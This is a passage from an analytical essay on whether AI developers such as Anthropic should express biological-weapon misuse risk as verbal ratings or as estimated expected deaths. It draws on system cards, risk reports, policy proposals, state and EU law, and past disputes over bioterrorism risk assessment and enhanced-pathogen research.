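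Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with "substantial uncertainty". On its face, that is a worse rating than known weapons received, yet Anthropic had fewer protections against novel ones. It relied on monitoring what its models could do and had not extended its classifiers to all the research that might contribute to a novel weapon, in part because blocking that much biology research could hold back useful science. Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, seemed too weak to help much with developing such a weapon.

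A rating describes the risk that remains after any safeguards, so it does not translate directly into restrictions. The risk from known weapons could be rated "very low" because of heavy safeguards, and the risk from novel weapons "low" because the models were not yet capable enough to need such safeguards.

It is also unclear whether a rating measures probability alone or probability weighted by damage. If "low" and "very low" describe only probability, novel weapons must account for most of the expected harm, because they would be both more likely and far more destructive. If the ratings already include damage, the difference between the two dangers may be small. Anthropic's phrase "contribution to catastrophic risk" fits both readings.

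METR (2026), an outside review of the chapter on automated research that drew on some unpublished material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". It found significant problems with the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of the results. The review did not cover the biological chapters, so it is not evidence that their ratings are wrong. It does show that informed readers can dispute a verbal rating by examining the argument, even without a numerical estimate.

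### Mythos 5 and Fable 5: a threshold not crossed, and safeguards anyway

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model considerably more capable than Opus 4.6. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of that assessment, Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1 and kept its risk rating at "very low but not negligible".

Two months later, the company released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with relevant safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It said it could not be fully confident of this, but that only compelling evidence to the contrary would have changed the classification.

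The judgment on CB-2, for novel weapons, was harder. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that it had crossed the threshold came from an exercise on protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to produce a plan. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three teams that included specialists. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

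However, Anthropic found that the model rarely came up with original ideas and tended to go along with a flawed plan, even when it had spotted the flaw. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, no team produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic added that AI models usually do worse in real work than on tests, and that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

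The wording of the threshold affected the outcome. In February, Anthropic had described the threshold for novel weapons as the ability to "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. By June it was using a later version of the policy with the CB-2 wording, which requires a model to stand in for scarce specialists. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". That description seems to meet the February threshold but falls short of the June one, because a model can help a team significantly and still be unable to replace its best scientist.

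The newer definition is more specific and so easier to test. But because it covers the whole path from design to release, a company can place a model below the threshold by pointing to one thing the model does badly.

Anthropic nevertheless added safeguards aimed at novel weapons. New classifiers stop Fable 5 from answering advanced biological research questions and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. Vetted researchers can apply to use the biological abilities of Mythos 5. The independent commentator thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" set off the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had favoured coverage over precision across its new classifiers to launch sooner, and it promised to improve them.

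Anthropic restricted a model even though it had placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, because it was worried about how much the model could help an expert team. This is consistent with weighing expected harm, since the damage would be so large that a moderate rise in its probability could justify action. It is also consistent with ordinary caution near a threshold that the company did not trust itself to locate exactly.

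Anthropic also assessed the risk from state attackers in words rather than numbers. It thought that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a "significant chance" of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority. An analyst would multiply the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds, but Anthropic gave no figure for either. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty".

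Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" in February and April, and "low but still not negligible" in June. The June card also described the analysis of known weapons as very similar to February's, so a reader has little basis for deciding whether dropping "very" meant that the risk had risen. The change could have been a mistake. Later that month, Anthropic corrected another rating in the same card, for the risk of misaligned behaviour by the model, from "low" to "very low" because the summary had not matched the body of the text. It left the biological rating unchanged.

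### Revisions after June

Anthropic classified its next major model, Claude Opus 5, in much the same way. In the system card for that model, released in July 2026, Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic said the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons, but noted that it was uncertain about this.

The second Risk Report, published in August 2026, contained a more serious revision. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

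The February rating had relied on those classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, says the disclosure led to a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of the verdict on known weapons. It adds that none of the ratings that worsened went above "low".

The two exposure figures are the closest Anthropic has come to publishing an input for the likelihood of misuse. With a base rate of attempted attacks, an analyst could have used them to make a rough estimate of expected deaths. If, for illustration, one person in a million attempted a biological attack each year, 50,000 people would make 0.05 attempts a year. If access to an unprotected model raised the chance of success per attempt from 0.05% to 0.075%, and a success killed a million people, that access would have added 12.5 expected deaths a year. If the true rate of attempts were a hundred times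 lower, it would have added about one expected death every eight years. The contractors may also have been less dangerous than the general public, or less likely to ask about weapons. Without any of these inputs, a reader knows that the rating became worse but cannot judge whether it worsened by the right amount.

Outside experts have also questioned the evidence behind later decisions on novel weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's determination for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to work with third parties on new CB-2 tests, run larger studies with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. MCNAIR said that, to its knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated CB-2 test in a system card published in May 2026.

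The table places the main documents on the four-step scale. At step 2 the developer states likelihood in words, at step 3 it gives some factors as numbers, and at step 4 it gives the full product.

| Date and document | Conclusion in words | Figures given | Restriction | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, ASL-3 report on Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 | None for the risk itself; the company separately estimated how often its safeguards would fail | Classifiers against help with biological weapons; exemptions for vetted users | 2 |
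| September 2025, post on biorisk | "low-probability/high-impact" | Scores from trials with and without Claude | No new restriction | 3 |
| February 2026, Risk Report, known weapons | "very low but not negligible" | Test scores, an uplift factor, cost of COVID-19 | ASL-3 for models as capable as Opus 4 or better | 3 |
| February 2026, Risk Report, novel weapons | "low", with "substantial uncertainty" | Test scores | Monitoring of abilities; no classifiers designed for this danger | 3 |
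| June 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, known weapons | Treated as CB-1; "low but still not negligible" | Test scores | ASL-3 protections | 3 |
| June 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, novel weapons | CB-2 not crossed; "low, but higher than for any previous model" | Test scores, estimated working days saved | New biology classifiers on Fable 5; vetted access to Mythos 5 | 3 |
| August 2026, second Risk Report, known weapons | February verdict revised for the worse | People and exchanges not covered by the classifiers | Existing classifiers, with an eleven-month gap that ended in April | 3 |

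### How much of the reasoning a reader can reconstruct

A careful reader can work out how Anthropic ranks the dangers and most of its reasons. It ranks pandemic agents above chemical weapons because a single attack with a pandemic agent could do more damage. The reader can also follow the rule that puts new models under ASL-3, which depends on comparing them with Opus 4 and requires no risk estimate. The size of the worst outcomes is clear to within a factor of a few, at least for a pandemic like COVID-19.

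The likelihood is much harder to work out. Anthropic gives no figure for how many people attempt biological attacks each year, how often they would succeed without AI, or how much its models would raise that rate outside a test. Its figure for how rarely the safeguards fail covers only the last obstacle an attacker faces. Anthropic also removed some passages from the public version for public safety, including one of the ways an attacker might get help from a model, so it may have worked out some of the missing steps without publishing them.

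Readers can't infer Anthropic's tolerance for risk from its decisions. That would require at least a rough estimate of expected harm for each model the company restricted or left unrestricted, and the public documents contain only words such as "limited" and "significant". A company could use those words whether it tolerates a great deal of expected harm or very little.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has a rough damage estimate for biological attacks. It says it makes such estimates for some dangers, and its citation of Righetti's report indicates that its staff knew of at least one published method for making one. If the company has done the calculation for biology, "substantial" summarizes a number it chose not to publish. Otherwise, the word reflects the outcome of a discussion among people who, as of September 2025, did not agree that the number could be estimated.

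## The case for publishing expected deaths

Some critics argue that a developer that thinks its model slightly raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack should publish the number of deaths it expects as a result and defend its decision to go ahead. They accept that the estimate would be rough, but point out that outsiders cannot challenge a risk described only as "very low".

### Greenblatt's demand

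Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the demand in 2025 about models already on the market. He thought OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could plausibly give amateurs substantial help with biological weapons, but none had the safeguards that its developer's own framework would require if they could. All three outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which he considered perhaps the best measure of the most relevant skills. He knew of no public test that ruled the danger out. Anthropic's written uplift trial came closest, but the company had published few details, and nobody had run the trial on the other two models.

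Greenblatt put the chance that o3 was over the threshold at perhaps 35%, assuming skilled users had drawn out its full ability. He stressed that he was not calling any of the three models likely to be over its threshold, and said that he was not an expert in some of the relevant fields and that much of his understanding was second hand.

He argued that companies should have stated their uncertainty in specific terms, ideally with numbers. In his view, they should also have had qualified outsiders with no conflict of interest audit the decision and publish their own conclusions, including how unsure they were. If a company had no safeguards ready but believed that release was worth the expected deaths, it should have acknowledged the level of deaths and explained its reasoning.

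Greenblatt's last demand, for a death figure, applies only when a company leaves out a restriction that its own framework calls for.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 35% chance that its new model is over the threshold and estimates that, if it is, unrestricted access would add 500 expected deaths a year. The developer wants to release the model now, three months before its safeguards will be finished. Releasing early would add 0.35 × 500 × 0.25, or about 44 expected deaths. The developer could argue that the benefits of three months of earlier access outweigh those deaths, and critics could dispute the 35%, the 500 or the claimed benefits separately. If the developer says only that it "cannot rule out" dangerous ability, critics do not know which part of its judgment to dispute.

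Greenblatt considered the risk from these releases small compared with the risk from future models. He still objected, because a company that goes ahead in such a case may also handle later, harder decisions badly. He recognised that companies hold back details of their biological tests for fear of helping attackers, which is one reason he wanted auditors who could see them privately. One person who replied to him worried that a public admission might attract attackers, and suggested that companies report to a third party that would decide whether to publish.

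### Choosing a limit before testing the model

Greenblatt's demand concerns a single release. Earlier, in 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies decide in advance how much risk they would accept and set risk thresholds to match. They regard a model's capabilities, which companies use to set capability thresholds, as an imperfect proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

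Koessler and colleagues see a common unit as one advantage of setting limits on expected harm. A company that writes separate thresholds for biology and cybersecurity may tolerate far more risk in one than in the other without noticing. If it expressed both risks in expected deaths or dollars, it could put its safety effort where it would do the most good. They concede that the company could get this benefit from the estimates alone, without setting a limit.

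A limit adds a commitment to act on the estimate. It also makes it harder for a company to see a result and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. Because a limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for cheaper or better ones as the technology changes.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are mainly useful for helping to set capability thresholds. The company chooses a limit on risk, models the ways an ability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit.

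In an invented example, a company sets a limit of 500 added expected deaths a year. Attackers make two attempts a year, each with a 0.05% chance of success without AI, and a success kills one million people. The limit then allows the chance of success to rise by 0.025 percentage points, to 0.075%. This puts the threshold where a model makes attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and the company can design a trial to look for an effect of that size. If attempts were ten times rarer, the same limit would allow a factor of 6. The calculation replaces "meaningful" uplift with a figure, but the figure depends heavily on the base rate.

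For that reason among others, Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to base decisions on the limit alone. They think estimates of AI risk are currently too unreliable and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. A company that exceeded its risk limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They also warn that a limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates, or the company could ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no assessor estimates the total.

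Someone would also have to choose the limit, and limits differ widely across other industries. American aviation regulators limit the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing to 1 in a billion per flight hour. The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Many regulators also cap the risk of death to any one individual at about 1 in a million a year. Applied to a world population of about eight billion, that cap would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year. An attack with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing one million people would fall within the cap, although its probability is a thousand times higher than the most lenient limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people. An AI company could therefore publish a precise limit taken from a respected regulator and still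 permit a risk that other regulators would reject. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate bodies to set the level.

### How current frameworks score on numbers

Stelling and colleagues turned this argument into a marking scheme with 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The twelve companies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic) overall, with a median of 18%.

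They scored verbal and numerical statements of tolerance separately. A company could earn full marks on the first criterion by describing the outcomes it would not accept. Meta scored 75% for its list of catastrophic outcomes, and xAI scored 50% for its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion. The second criterion required a tolerance stated as severity multiplied by probability, and no company had one. OpenAI received 10% because it defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not say how probable such harm could be before it became unacceptable. Meta received 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

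Numerical capability thresholds were also rare, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for them. OpenAI earned credit for one outside biology, on models that speed up AI research. It applies if the company achieves a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its misuse safeguards. That seems harsh on xAI, which aims to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests.

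Stelling and colleagues also argue that a stated tolerance makes it easier to see when a company weakens its standards. For example, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. In version 3.0, the company dropped the figure and referred to "substantially accelerating" progress. Readers can see that the commitment became less specific because the earlier version included a number. The change would have been harder to judge if the company had replaced one adjective with another.

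These scores measure what companies have written, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more in private or less than it promised. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3. Their organisation, SaferAI, also develops methods for quantitative risk modelling, so it is not a neutral judge of how much numbers matter.

A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy good governance from older industries, but that the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

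### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues attempted the calculation in July 2026. They base their misuse thresholds on expected harm, in both cybersecurity and biology. For AI that automates AI research, they use the pace of progress instead, because they see no feasible way to model how such AI would lead to harm.

Their cybersecurity example starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimate that public access to the most capable models of spring 2026 would add about $68 billion a year. To bring the added cost below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, so they present the 1.5% as illustrative. But unlike a label such as "High", it gives an auditor a target to check,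 because a company can measure how often banned users get through its vetting or defeat its filters.

However, the cybersecurity threshold they propose is a test of a model's ability. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a fixed computing budget and a success rate clearly above zero. Anterola and colleagues write that this threshold would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. They use expected harm to show why the test matters and how strong the safeguards should be.

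In biology they stop earlier. They have no observed values for the number of sophisticated attacks, the chance that one succeeds or the deaths that would follow, so nobody can check an estimate against outcomes. They only describe a future threshold. Experts would estimate the model's effect on each step of an attack, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, the model multiplied the chance of success by more than a preset factor, such as two.

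That is an uplift ratio, and it includes neither the number of attempts nor the death toll. A company could fully adopt the proposal without publishing or even calculating expected deaths. The paper supports expected harm as a way to think about biological thresholds, but it does not show that a company could use an expected death figure as the threshold.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm above those thresholds. The harm must come from a single incident (Mayer Brown, 2025).

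Neither definition attaches a probability to the harm. The Californian text instead uses the words "foreseeable" and "material". A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a model helps someone kill a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, which a regulator might well call material. A company could reply that such an event is too remote to count, and the law provides no figure to settle the argument.

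The Californian definition requires a rough judgment about uplift. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm the model did not materially contribute to. A developer must therefore consider what its model adds beyond a library or search engine, but does not have to measure it.

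SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Developers must explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

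Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company can keep a promise to give a verbal rating by publishing one, but it can be caught exceeding a numerical limit it promised to stay under. The law thus gives a cautious company a small reason to avoid numbers.

The European Union comes closer to asking for an estimate. Its AI Act requires companies to consider the severity and probability of risks when they choose safeguards for the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code commit to modelling how each risk might arise and then estimating it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as assessing the probability and severity of every systemic risk they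 identify. Signatories must also set criteria for accepting a risk and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A developer obliged to assess probability may not have to express it as a number, since a rating such as "unlikely, but severe" also covers both probability and severity. OpenAI seems to take that view, at least in public, because its governance framework contains no probabilities.

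### Which benefits need a number

An audit, a shared test or a clear commitment in words would provide several of the benefits that advocates hope for, but others require at least a rough figure.

| Benefit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the tests support the company's conclusion | An independent audit with access to the test details |
| Stopping a company from excusing a bad result afterwards | A measurable threshold fixed in advance |
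| Treating equally capable models alike | A test that all companies share |
| Noticing that a company has weakened a commitment | Precise wording and a public explanation of each change |
| Deciding how much uplift is too much | A rough estimate of expected deaths |
| Weighing lives against the cost of a restriction | A rough estimate of expected deaths |
| Adding up the risk from several models | A rough estimate for each model |
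| Letting the public judge the risk a company accepts | A published estimate or range |

A common threshold on a shared test would have covered both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, two models from April 2026, without either company having to estimate the potential damage. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten runs, and that OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cybersecurity threshold.

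An audit can also expose a weak argument without an estimate of deaths, as METR did with Anthropic's rating of automated research. Greenblatt's own evidence about o3 was a missing test and a lack of published detail, and an auditor could have investigated both without knowing how many people attempt biological attacks.

Estimates of expected deaths can help a company decide which restrictions to keep. Suppose a company has two filters and describes each as reducing a "very low" risk. One prevents 500 expected deaths a year, while the other prevents one every two years and blocks ten times as much legitimate research. The company should relax the second filter first, but it can't tell that from the descriptions, which are the same. Even very rough estimates would be enough, because the filters differ by a factor of 1,000 in expected deaths prevented.

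Adding risks together also requires numbers. Five models rated "very low" risk could each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe in a year, for a total of about 1 in 2,000. They could also each add a 1 in 10 million chance, for a total of 1 in 2 million.

A company or regulator could gain most of these benefits from a private estimate. There is even a case for having a regulator complete the calculation. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many attackers exist and what they intend. Companies that sign the code already send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, so a company could include its uplift estimate there and leave the office to get a base rate from national security agencies.

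The argument for publishing the estimate rests mainly on consent. The people who would die in an attack have no part in the decision to release a model, and they cannot use a confidential figure to object to it. With a published range, even one as wide as 10 to 1,000 expected deaths a year, they could compare the risk with those they accept from other industries and ask what the company offers in return.

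## The case that fatality figures would mislead

Righetti's estimate for lone attackers with AI help, published in GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, ranges from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. Sceptics doubt that a company would inform anyone by publishing such a range. They object more to the reasoning behind it than to its width, because the reasoning covers attack steps that nobody has studied and probabilities that events are unlikely to confirm.

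### Untested steps in the chain

A threat model describes who might attack, how, and where an AI model would help them. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that determining whether AI raises biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a reliable way to test it. They reviewed the public evidence and found both lacking. They concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

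In the earliest of four chatbot studies, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift. The research organisation RAND included such a group in its study of 45 people and found no statistically significant difference, as did OpenAI in its own study. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave few details of its method. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, took part in three of the four studies.

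All four dealt with the early steps of getting information and planning. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that linked a chatbot's help to the later steps, from obtaining materials to releasing the biological agent.

An analyst estimating a death toll has to multiply estimates for every step, including the steps without evidence. Suppose a trial measures one of five steps precisely, and the analyst's guesses for the other four could each be too high or too low by a factor of three. The product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. If the company publishes only the product, readers cannot tell which step was measured and which were guessed, and they may trust the figure more than the words "very low" because it is a number.

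However, Peppin and colleagues themselves recommend "whole-chain risk analysis", in which biologists and risk specialists examine every stage from materials to release. An analyst who did this would have most of the factors needed to estimate expected deaths and could see the gaps. A company that calls a risk "very low but not negligible" also relies on judgments about the unstudied steps, but does not show them. The objection is therefore strongest against an expected-deaths figure published without its inputs.

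More evidence has appeared since Peppin and colleagues circulated the first version of their paper in December 2024. Anthropic's written trial of Claude Opus 4 found a gain, but in a 2025 laboratory trial, novices with language models did no better at bench work than those with only the internet. That result favours the sceptics, at least for models from mid-2025, which developers have since surpassed. It also gave analysts a measurement of something they previously had to guess. Several of Peppin's co-authors work for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop models, so they are not neutral, and neither is SaferAI on the other side.

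### No track record for rare events

Another objection applies even when an analyst shows every input. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster needs some basis for persuading a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine physics with thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. A forecaster with neither a record nor a theory can only ask people to trust their judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

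In a 2022 tournament on human extinction from AI, the more worried AI experts gave estimates at least 100 times as high as those of the less worried superforecasters, even after months of trying to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's track record does not help with rare events. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another is just as good except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to events with a one-in-a-million chance. To be 95% sure of ranking the first above the second, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

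The same difficulty arises with biological attacks. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 0.3% and another at 0.03%, so that their estimates of expected deaths differ tenfold. The chance of thirty years without such an attack is 91% under the first estimate and 99% under the second. It would take about 1,100 years without one for the evidence to favour the second estimate by twenty to one.

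Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters' errors tend to be overestimates. Under one popular scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can never recover, while overestimates of rare events barely affect the score. A forecaster who is unsure therefore does best by choosing a figure near the top of her range.

Biological attacks are a little easier to estimate than extinction, because the Aum Shinrikyo sect in Japan and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States provide a small historical record. Estimates of the number of future attempts still rest mostly on judgment.

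Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject, and that a guess does not qualify. This argument is weaker when a company restricts its own product. But the main reason to publish a fatality estimate is to let the public and regulators use it, so the objection applies again once the company publishes the figure. People exposed to the risk could equally demand a justification from a company that calls the risk "very low", since that judgment has no track record to support it either.

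Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, starts from the same shortage of data and points out that analysts have ways to express uncertainty other than asking experts for a probability.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker, unlike an earthquake or a failing valve, can study the defences and change plans. American risk analysts argued for years about whether this rules out ordinary probability estimates.

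The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. Dozens of weapons experts judged the probability that terrorists would select a given target, select a given pathogen, obtain it and so on. Computer models estimated the casualties. The analysts then ranked 28 biological agents by combining the probabilities with the casualty estimates. Critics want AI developers to combine probability and casualties in much the same way for their models.

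At the department's request, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the work. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identified mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. Five committee members explained the criticism for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). The disease models required inputs that nobody had measured, which created an "illusion regarding the precision of the results", and the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as though those choices were natural hazards.

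Parnell and colleagues illustrate this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the same method would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aeroplanes as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant. But the terrorists picked the plan that best served their aims rather than choosing at random.

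The example counts more against ranking single scenarios than against adding them up. Any one combination of target and weapon may look negligible, but a thousand combinations with a 1 in 100,000 chance each add up to 1%. An expected-deaths figure for an AI model should include all of them. The total will still be too low if the experts fail to imagine the plan that the attackers find best.

The committee wanted the analysis to derive the terrorists' choice of attack instead of relying on an expert's guess. One proposed method calculates which attack would best achieve the terrorists' objectives, given the defences they can see. In its response to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) called the use of expert probabilities a matter of legitimate scientific debate and said that intelligence analysts had already considered how terrorists think. It also argued that the committee's approach assumed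 attackers know too much, because even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict what a biological attack would do. A simpler method that DHS had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement supports the order of the ranking more than it supports the size of any estimated death toll.

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, took the argument further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking picks the middle one, because he expects defences against the top two and the bottom two look impractical. The attacks that the experts called most likely then have no chance of happening. An attacker who doubts his own judgment might instead copy whatever the experts think is most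 likely to succeed, which would make their estimate come true.

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or of both plans to 200,000 each. Following a conventional analysis, the defender would expect plan B and spend the whole budget on defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, he will switch to A the 40% of the time that B would fail. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

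Barry Ezell, who had defended the department's approach, objected that analysts do account for terrorists' knowledge. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot account for what only the terrorists know.

For an AI developer, the most vulnerable assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. In the earlier example of two attempts a year, a model that made each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed added 500 expected deaths a year. If the model also drew in people who had held back only because they expected to fail, and attempts rose to four a year, it would add 2,000. An analyst who multiplied the old base rate by the measured uplift would miss three quarters of the added deaths.

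A published total would help an attacker little, but a step-by-step breakdown could show him which obstacles the company considers weakest. Readers need that breakdown to judge whether to trust the total. A private audit of the kind Greenblatt wants would avoid publishing the breakdown, but the public would then have to rely on the auditor.

Brown and Cox still recommend using numbers, but as a set of probabilities that fit what the defender knows. The defender then chooses the action whose worst result across that set is least bad. A company could use a range of expected deaths in this way without claiming that any one value was right.

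### The dispute over enhanced pathogens

Scientists have already argued publicly about expected deaths from biological research. In 2011 two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Supporters said the work would help prepare for a pandemic, and critics feared that an accident could start one.

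Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They used recorded infections among staff in high-containment laboratories, and the chance that one infected worker would start wider spread, to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% probability of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did such work. Including the death toll, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. At a probability of 0.1%, those totals correspond to pandemics that kill 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

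Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the record of laboratories in general did not apply to his own, which had extra containment and specially trained staff. He lowered his risk estimate to account for this and concluded that an infection would escape from his laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years. Even if the resulting pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, that frequency implies only about 0.04 expected deaths a year. Lynn Klotz, a biosecurity analyst, challenged the calculation in a comment published that year and considered an escape far more likely.

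The two sides disagreed much more about the chance of an escape than about how bad a pandemic would be. Fouchier's frequency is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Much of that gap comes from whether the estimate uses the general record or one laboratory's procedures, and from how much each precaution is assumed to reduce the risk. If five precautions each cut the risk tenfold and fail independently, they cut it 100,000-fold. But if one tired worker ignoring a torn glove can defeat several of them at once, the real reduction may be closer to a hundredfold.

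The numbers did not settle the dispute. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014, two months before Lipsitch and Inglesby's article appeared. It commissioned a risk and benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, which mostly compared altered strains with natural ones because it lacked the data on human error needed for absolute figures. When officials lifted the pause in December 2017, they asked reviewers to judge whether each project's potential benefits justified its risks, and set no numerical limit.

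The figures in this exchange let readers see that Lipsitch and Inglesby disagreed with Fouchier about accident records and whether safety measures work independently, both of which researchers can investigate. Readers could not have seen this if Lipsitch and Inglesby had written only "unacceptably high" and Fouchier only "negligible". But Fouchier's figure also supports part of the sceptics' case. A waiting time more than twice the age of the universe looks like a result, though it mostly reflects a decision to multiply several risk reductions together.

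### The 2025 survey of experts and forecasters

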